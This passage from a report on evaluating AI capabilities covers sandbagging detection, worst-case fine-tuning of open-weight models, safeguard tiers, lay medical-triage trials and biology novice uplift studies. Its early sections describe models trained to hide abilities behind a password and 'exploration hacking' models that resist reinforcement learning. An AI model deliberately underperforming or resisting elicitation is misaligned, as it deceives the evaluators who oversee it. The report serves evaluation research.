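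The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct example exposed one of the underperforming models, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Afterwards, the researchers found that the same training would have raised the other underperforming model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training did much more than undo the password's restriction.

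Some harmless models improved too, one of them by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game. The opponent always played the same moves, so the models could repeat the winning sequence, which means the evaluators had supplied that ability by showing them the game. Training the models not to refuse did not recover any abilities and lowered most of their scores.

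These false alarms are a serious problem for someone trying to prove that a model is hiding an ability. They matter less for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model will get the higher score whether the ability was hidden or only badly elicited. However, the test was small, and both underperforming models came from the same original model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

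In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that tests of an open-weight model should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues acted as such a party, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, they trained the model with a web browser on specialist tasks, including finding errors in laboratory procedures, and removed its refusals. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line and a browser, and kept professional-level puzzles for the final test. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, then a leading OpenAI model.

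In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and could use the browser. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored below it on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

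The cybersecurity training barely helped. The gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model got through a simulated network without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several possible actions added no more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

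Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, so they underestimated what people could get from the three rival open-weight models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. But the comparison can't show that the total risk is acceptable. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

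I find the cybersecurity result less reassuring. The model often wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and METR would probably count some of those failures as spurious. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple. A later user with a better scaffold might therefore get better results from the same weights.

The test also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which a model could in principle resist. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good solutions in biosecurity and AI research while performing normally elsewhere. They then tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning, using a biosecurity setup that imitated OpenAI's. This failed because the models rarely made the attempts that would have earned a reward, but supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly recovered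 the abilities. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss behaved like this, and its biology scores rose during training. But evaluators who see no improvement from reinforcement learning should try supervised fine-tuning before concluding that the ability is absent.

### Who could repeat the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, strong technical skills, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data. Few criminals and almost no ordinary users fit this description. Assembling some of the biology data also required more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

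OpenAI described its methods only in outline and didn't release the fine-tuned models, so nobody can download them. Someone else could do similar work and publish the resulting model, which others could then obtain at almost no cost. People have already published versions of many open-weight models with the refusals removed. Since most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, a user of such a version might get much of the benefit without paying for specialist training. The user would still need suitable hardware and enough knowledge to judge the answers, and the model would be some way behind the best closed ones.

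Fine-tuning on a few examples costs far less than OpenAI's experiment, but someone has to supply the correct answers. A person who can already solve a dangerous problem has less need of the model's help. Evaluators can hire a specialist to write the examples, so they may recover an ability that a novice with the same weights could not.

### Six levels of access

| Level | Who has it | What the user can change | Safeguards |
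|---|---|---|---|
| Standard app | The public, with some models for subscribers only | The prompt, uploaded files and a few settings | On |
| Developer interface | Anyone who opens an account and pays | Also the scaffold, the tools and the token budget | On |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers of companies that offer it | Also the model's behaviour, through training examples | The company still controls access |
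| Vetted programme | Organisations that apply and qualify | Much the same as the developer interface | Looser in approved fields |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Everything, including the parameters | The user can remove them |
| Internal model | The developer's staff, and some outside evaluators for a limited time | Everything, for the staff | Off when a test requires it |

A user can get past the first two steps with money and some skill. Admission to the vetted programme depends on who the applicant is. Only employees and invited users can access the internal model.

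Which level of access lets a user do more depends on the task. A user of open weights has complete control over a weaker model, while a member of a vetted programme has a stronger model but can't change its parameters. For a hard hacking problem, the stronger model may help more than any amount of fine-tuning.

### One model for two groups of users

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general sale and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable is available in the app to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise subscribers.

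When a Fable user asks about biology or cybersecurity, the safeguards may send the question to a weaker model. In most Claude apps, Opus 4.8 answers questions flagged for cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those flagged for biology. Developers have to set up this fallback themselves.

The effect on a user's results depends on how often the safeguards redirect their tasks to the fallback model. If a share f of tasks is redirected, and the main model solves a share A of its tasks while the fallback solves B, the overall score is (1 − f)A + fB. If A is 80% and B is 50%, a user with 5% of tasks redirected would score 78.5% and might never notice the loss, while a security researcher with every task redirected would score 50%. Real differences could be larger, because the fallback model may also refuse.

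When the arrangement began in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or software flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

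Published scores can obscure this difference. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 page, three entries in the Fable column are Mythos scores (76.3% and 89.6% on two cybersecurity tests and 85.1% on protein design). Anthropic labels them correctly, but a hurried reader could still mistake them for the performance a subscriber gets. The page gives no Fable scores for those tests.

Fable got 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks and the only test with scores for both versions. The gap was larger for an earlier pair of models. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two comparisons used different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards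 became more precise.

Mythos users don't have access to the model's full capabilities either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Mythos as having its own safeguards, designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The October programme has three tiers, so even approved security teams have different levels of access.

Good access also doesn't guarantee a good result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 believed this. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, and the teams had trouble with the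 software around it. The participants estimated their own gains, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that didn't have the model.

### When safeguards change or fail

What ordinary users can get from a model can change several times while the model stays the same. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. After someone found a way around its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and the public lost access. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology that could also serve harmful purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

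The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported. Safeguards sometimes fail, so a company can't treat the Fable score as the upper limit of what any member of the public could reach. The Mythos score is a poor estimate of ordinary use because most people don't try to get around safeguards and wouldn't know how. Only trials with real beginners can show how often safeguards stop them.

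A sensible report would therefore give both figures, along with separate tests of the safeguards, which the company should repeat after release.

### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can't do most of this work without the developer's help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes from a helpful-only version. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal activity. White-box access lets them fully inspect and alter that activity and design their own training methods.

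The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result. The experiments with password-locked models support at least grey-box access for any test meant to rule out a dangerous ability. In the blind test, prompting alone misled the investigators, but fine-tuning on one example brought out the full ability of both underperforming models.

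Deeper access is risky for the company because evaluators might leak commercial secrets or details of how the safeguards work, and a dishonest one could misuse a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, letting evaluators work through a controlled interface, and issuing accounts that expire. Evaluators also need information, such as the company's own test results and whether they came from a fine-tuned version. Otherwise they may repeat work or misread a difference between their score and the company's.

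The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5, and in 2025 AISI and the safety organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short deadlines favour prompting over fine-tuning, because fine-tuning takes time to prepare for each kind of task. In the blind test, the investigators were allowed to train the models but had no time to set up training for tasks that used tools. One of the two underperforming models hid its ability only on a task that used tools, and the investigators judged that model harmless.

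## Measuring what everyday users get from the same models

Researchers studying what the public gets from a model need volunteers more than special access. Most of the evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as deciding whether a headache needs a doctor, because anyone can safely attempt them in an experiment. Health questions are also a large part of real use. One in four users sends ChatGPT a health-related prompt every week, and over 40 million people do so every day, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026).

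### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They used ten medical scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

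The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each had a chat window with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The team also gave the full scenarios to the models without a participant. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, about 60 points lower, and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the action. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which would mean a success rate of about 48% if 34% of the people using models succeeded, so the uplift on conditions was negative.

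The scoring may have slightly favoured the models. A list of conditions counted as correct if any one of them matched, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone in real pain might try harder or think less clearly. All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap.

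### Where the right answers disappeared

The transcripts contain an intermediate figure, which is how often the model named a relevant condition at some point in the conversation.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
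| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points of the drop came from cases where the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more came from cases where it mentioned one but the participant didn't list a relevant one. When a model named a relevant condition, at most half of the participants listed one. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to participants giving incomplete or misrepresented information, but on these figures that explains less than half of it.

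Participants were only slightly better than chance at picking correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct.

A stronger model didn't obviously help either. GPT-4o on its own chose the best action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 did, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

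### Tests that leave out the person

Trials with volunteers are slow, so evaluators would like a faster substitute. One of the two substitutes Bean and colleagues tried was a set of 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the volunteers' scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded at that scenario.

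They also had a language model play the patient and consult another model. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real participants did, and had trouble with different scenarios. An evaluator who relied on them would have overestimated how well real users do and would not have learned which scenarios those users find difficult.

Some tests of newer products have the same limitation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, also published in *Nature Medicine*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the model to answer with a letter from A to D and suppressed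 clarifying questions, which isn't how people use a chatbot. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios in both an exam format and the style of a patient's message, and attribute the failures to the format. A standalone score can therefore be too low for ordinary use as well as too high. But researchers wrote the patients' messages here too, so the study can't show what a worried person would have typed or done next.

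*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its entry in the trial database run by Veeva, it compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. It also records each person's first guess without help, so it can show whether using the model led people away from a correct guess.

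### Incomplete questions and short conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. Participants had every detail in front of them but didn't know which ones mattered. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

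Doctors ask questions to turn a patient's vague complaint into a usable description of the problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between the two the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Benchmark questions skip this stage because someone has already written the problem out in full.

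Breda and colleagues tested whether a model could interview users about their symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described real symptoms to five versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version was told only to keep to health topics, so the user decided what to mention and when to stop, as in an ordinary chat. The other four had to interview the user first. Two worked from the standard questions that doctors learn, and two chose their own questions but had to continue for a set number of turns.

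The team counted a case as correct if the model's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the person later reported getting from a health professional. Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average with an interview than without one. Versions that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and versions that chose their own in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring a longer conversation therefore seems to matter more than the exact questions.

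Users needed no skill to get the improvement, because the developers had built that skill into the instructions. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list rather than the user's conclusion. In the Oxford trial, most of the loss came after the model had named the right condition, and an interview may not prevent that.

The alternative is to teach the user. Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* describes a planned trial by Capital Medical University in which some participants will get a three-minute lesson before using ChatGPT or Gemini. If the lesson raises their scores, closing this part of the gap takes very little teaching.

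### Recognising a good answer

People who don't know a subject find it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and complete, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. Among ChatGPT's replies, those the physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for the laypeople to understand. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the Oxford result, where participants did barely better than choosing at random.

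Users can trust a model too much or too little. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students with basic knowledge of machine learning an hour to repair a program that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had planted three problems in it. The students worked with the small ChatGPT model that free accounts then offered. The researchers scored each repaired program on new data. The untouched program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32.

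The students' programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse. Every student identified at least one problem, but only two dealt with all three. Some followed bad advice. When a student asked for code based on a wrong theory, ChatGPT would supply it without questioning the theory. Others ignored good advice, often because ChatGPT had answered a broad question with a list of ten or more possible fixes and they couldn't tell which ones mattered.

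The students who did best mostly asked specific questions as part of their own plan, while those who asked "What is wrong with this code?" and followed the reply generally did worse. Final scores correlated strongly with scores on a short machine learning quiz (0.93), but not with the students' self-reported experience. The sample was only eight people, but the results suggest that a model may help most when the user already knows part of the answer.

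### How much the wording matters

If a model's success depended on small changes in wording, ordinary users would lose a great deal just by phrasing things differently from a benchmark. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording on four benchmarks and 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They generated several paraphrases of each question, discarded any that changed the meaning, and switched off the randomness in the models' answers. The table shows some of their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

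| Model | Original wording correct | At least one paraphrase correct | Every wording correct | Failures on the original that a paraphrase fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 69.0% | 29.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 38.0% |

The difference between the first two columns shrinks from about 17 points for GPT-3.5 to 6 for the strongest model in the table, but the last column hardly changes. Stronger models fail on fewer questions, yet when they do fail, another wording works about as often as it does for weaker models.

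Results differ on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the difference fell from 14 points for GPT-3.5 to under 3 for GPT-4.1, and paraphrases also fixed a smaller share of the failures. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the difference grew from 6 points to 11. It was small for GPT-3.5 because that model could answer so few of the questions under any wording. Faghih and colleagues find that the difference tends to be largest for models of middling ability on a given benchmark.

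Rewording usually lowered the average score by no more than 5 points. It makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and these changes nearly cancel out. A person who asks once, in their own words, and includes all the relevant information can expect roughly the benchmark's score. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 60-point gap like the one in the Oxford trial, where people also left out facts and passed over correct answers.

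A follow-up, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, defines a question's accessibility, A, as the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. For k different wordings of each question, they then calculate two averages over the whole benchmark:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k wordings of a question gets a correct answer, much as pass@k is the chance that at least one of k repeated attempts does. Reliable@k is the chance that all k wordings get a correct answer. Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has an independent 60% chance of success with each wording of every question. Both score 60% on a single try. With five wordings, the first model stays at 60% on both measures, but the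 second has an Access@5 of 99% and a Reliable@5 of 8%. An evaluator searching for hidden ability would prefer the second model, while someone who has to depend on each answer would prefer the first.

Real models differ in this way, if less dramatically. About half the pairs of models with nearly equal averages changed places depending on which measure the team used. For the typical model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions and 20% to 24% of mathematics problems. Randomness alone doesn't explain the effect, because in 11 of 12 comparisons, five different wordings were significantly more likely to produce at least one correct answer than five attempts at the same wording, by up to 9.7 points.

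Some of this instability may come from paraphrases that changed the question. Human annotators agreed with the team's checks on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. If 3% of paraphrases had changed the question, about a fifth of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty version, which would lower the share that a model answers correctly in every wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* also gives two figures for how often GPT-4.1 solved every wording of a GSM8K problem, 70.0% and 87.2%.

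As with extra attempts, users who can't check the answers get little of the gain from rewording. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question before answering it. The share of correct SimpleQA answers rose for six of seven models, but for GPT-3.5 it rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-3.5 had mostly stopped declining to answer, so a user who believed every answer would have been worse off.

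### Default settings and paid plans

When GPT-5 was new, free users could choose the "think longer" option once a day, and a €23 monthly subscription removed the limit, according to ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* OpenAI's count of 40 million people asking about health every day doesn't show how many used such a setting. That share could greatly affect the accuracy users get. If a model were right 80% of the time with reasoning and 60% without, and people turned reasoning on for one question in ten, they would get correct answers 62% of the time on average.

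How much the reasoning setting helps depends on the question. With reasoning on, the small open-weight model Qwen3 4B rose from 35.7% to 67.5% on TruthfulQA, though on a somewhat smaller set of questions. Its SimpleQA score stayed at 1.7%, presumably because thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, reasoning lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 3 points on average, and the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

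Newer models don't always give better advice either. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each, asking whether the patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or none. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored highest, at 78%, and newer models did no better overall than older ones. Someone who pays for a better plan so they can ask about symptoms may therefore gain less than a programmer whose agent can run for hours.

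People who use a model heavily don't necessarily use it well. Two of the eight students in Bo and colleagues' study seemed to be experienced and enthusiastic ChatGPT users, and both tended to let it lead because they trusted it so much. Someone who uses a model every day learns which settings exist and how to phrase a request, but still has to know the subject to notice a wrong answer.

### When beginners do very well

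Some people without much expertise do get excellent results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it chose the correct diagnosis.

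That is an uplift of 45 percentage points, in the same broad field where the Oxford participants had none. The students knew what the medical terms meant, so they could probably describe a case fully and judge whether a suggestion fitted. The choice of cases matters too, because the Oxford scenarios were about common conditions, on which people did fairly well with a search engine, whereas an unaided student had almost no chance of naming the rare disease. The same model can therefore show a large or a small uplift, depending on how much the control group already knows. This also applies to trials of novices on biology tasks.

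The Fitbit users had no medical training. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the model did. When only one of the two was right, the odds were about 2.6 to 1 that it was the model. The clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so this doesn't show that the app is better than seeing a doctor. Still, people with no special skill got an expert-level list from a cheap public model, because a few lines of instructions made it ask for the information it needed.

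Amateurs can also do well when software checks the result, as in RAND's hacking challenges, and mathematics should suit them for the same reason. A well-posed problem from a published list already contains everything the model needs, so an amateur can paste it into a chat window, and a paid plan provides the long reasoning. The amateur may be unable to follow the resulting proof, but if the model can also write it in a proof checker's formal language, the checker can test it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is much less work than finding the proof. Without a checker, the amateur has to persuade a mathematician to read the proof.

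## Testing novices with AI on biology tasks

Researchers can't safely give volunteers a dangerous virus to see whether AI helps them work with it, so they choose harmless tasks that require similar knowledge or skills. They then compare novices who have AI with novices who don't. Two such studies from 2026 seem to disagree. AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions in one study, but made no clear difference to whether they completed the main laboratory work in the other.

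### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people similar to the population they want to study, such as students with no laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, so the two groups should differ only by chance and in their access to AI. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and ideally the scorers don't know which group each result came from.

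Many studies report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the risk ratio is 2. The odds ratio instead compares the odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Here the odds are 0.11 without AI and 0.25 with it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The two ratios are close when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has a risk ratio of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4.

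A standalone score depends on the model and the test setup, while the result of an uplift trial also depends on the participants. Suppose a participant has to ask a useful question, the model has to answer it correctly, and the participant has to recognise that the answer is right and carry it out. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the participant succeeds 41% of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 51%, whereas a perfect user with the original model would reach 80%. The success rate alone doesn't show which step caused the failures, so researchers also have to test the model on its own and read the conversations.

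*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists problems that are particularly likely in AI trials. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the uplift look smaller, and a company may update its model halfway through. The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005 for a new causal claim, while many fields accept one below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. According to the guidelines, a single trial provides evidence about one combination of models, tasks and people, so a result for students in 2025 may not hold for other users or later models.

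### Novices answering questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten novices, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They had AI for some tasks and not for others. The other 47 novices had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without AI.

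Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Participants with AI access could compare answers from several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use a Google tool that searches the web and writes a research report.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. This uplift was large, but novices with AI still failed most of the time. The study's summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats this, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%, starting from 5%.

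The table gives results for five of the sets. A dash means Zhang and colleagues show the score only in a chart or didn't measure it.

| Task set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Model alone | Novices with AI, as a share of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | — | — |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) | 100% |
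| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | — | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% | 51% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | — | 42.2% | — | 60.5% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | — | 27.8% | — | 21.1% (best model) | 132% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. It also doesn't show what the experts would have scored with the same models.

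### Why the novices fell behind the models

On MBCT, novices with AI scored only about half as high as a model alone, even though they had more time, several models and the internet. The researchers gave the model a plain prompt with no worked examples, so it had no advantage from elaborate elicitation on these question sets. People in the Oxford medical trial similarly failed to use much of their models' ability.

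Some novices probably rejected correct answers from the models. The researchers reported that 83.1% of novices tried to check the models' answers and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe. Novices who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense if the models' answers were far more reliable than the novices' own judgment.

The choice of model may also explain part of the gap. The standalone scores for MBCT and LAB-Bench appear to come from the best model on each test, and novices had no way of knowing which model that was. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the most messages, but only a third of the total.

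Humanity's Last Exam seems to show the opposite, since novices with AI beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured questions. The evidence for this is weak, because the set had only 18 questions. The novices' score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers, about one more than the best model's score implies. Some participants also found questions from this exam online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

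Novices often couldn't tell how well they had done, although those with AI judged this somewhat better. Among participants who said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

AI didn't help on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper, so the participants without AI didn't have to search for it. The instructions also left out a required part of the task. The results on the six question sets depend on the habits of only ten people. Some participants in the study also had experience testing models or writing prompts, so a typical beginner might get less from the same models.

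### What the safeguards figure means

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but this figure is not enough to support that conclusion.

Participants wrote a short reflection after each task, and the suggested questions didn't mention safeguards. A language model then read the reflections and labelled any complaints about refusals or filters. Someone who met a refusal but didn't write about it would count as having had no difficulty. The labels may also be unreliable, since the same software applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of the cases without AI. The published percentages for people with AI all fit a total of 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the study, so some people were probably counted more than once.

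The safeguards did block some requests. When the researchers tested four models without participants on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6% figure is reasonable evidence that refusals weren't a common complaint among participants. Measuring how well the safeguards worked would require logging every refusal and checking whether the person got the information anyway.

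### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing this kind of physical laboratory work. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, with 153 people and 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

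All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off, so refusals should explain little of the result.

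Participants received a goal for each of five tasks and access to a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to work out a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were safe, and together they imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

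The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no evidence that AI helped people finish (p = 0.759). The table shows success rates for each task, calculated from the differences and ratios Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
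| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded at that task with AI and 62.5% without it. This comparison, one of several, had a p-value of 0.025, which meets the usual standard but not the stricter one in the guidelines. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

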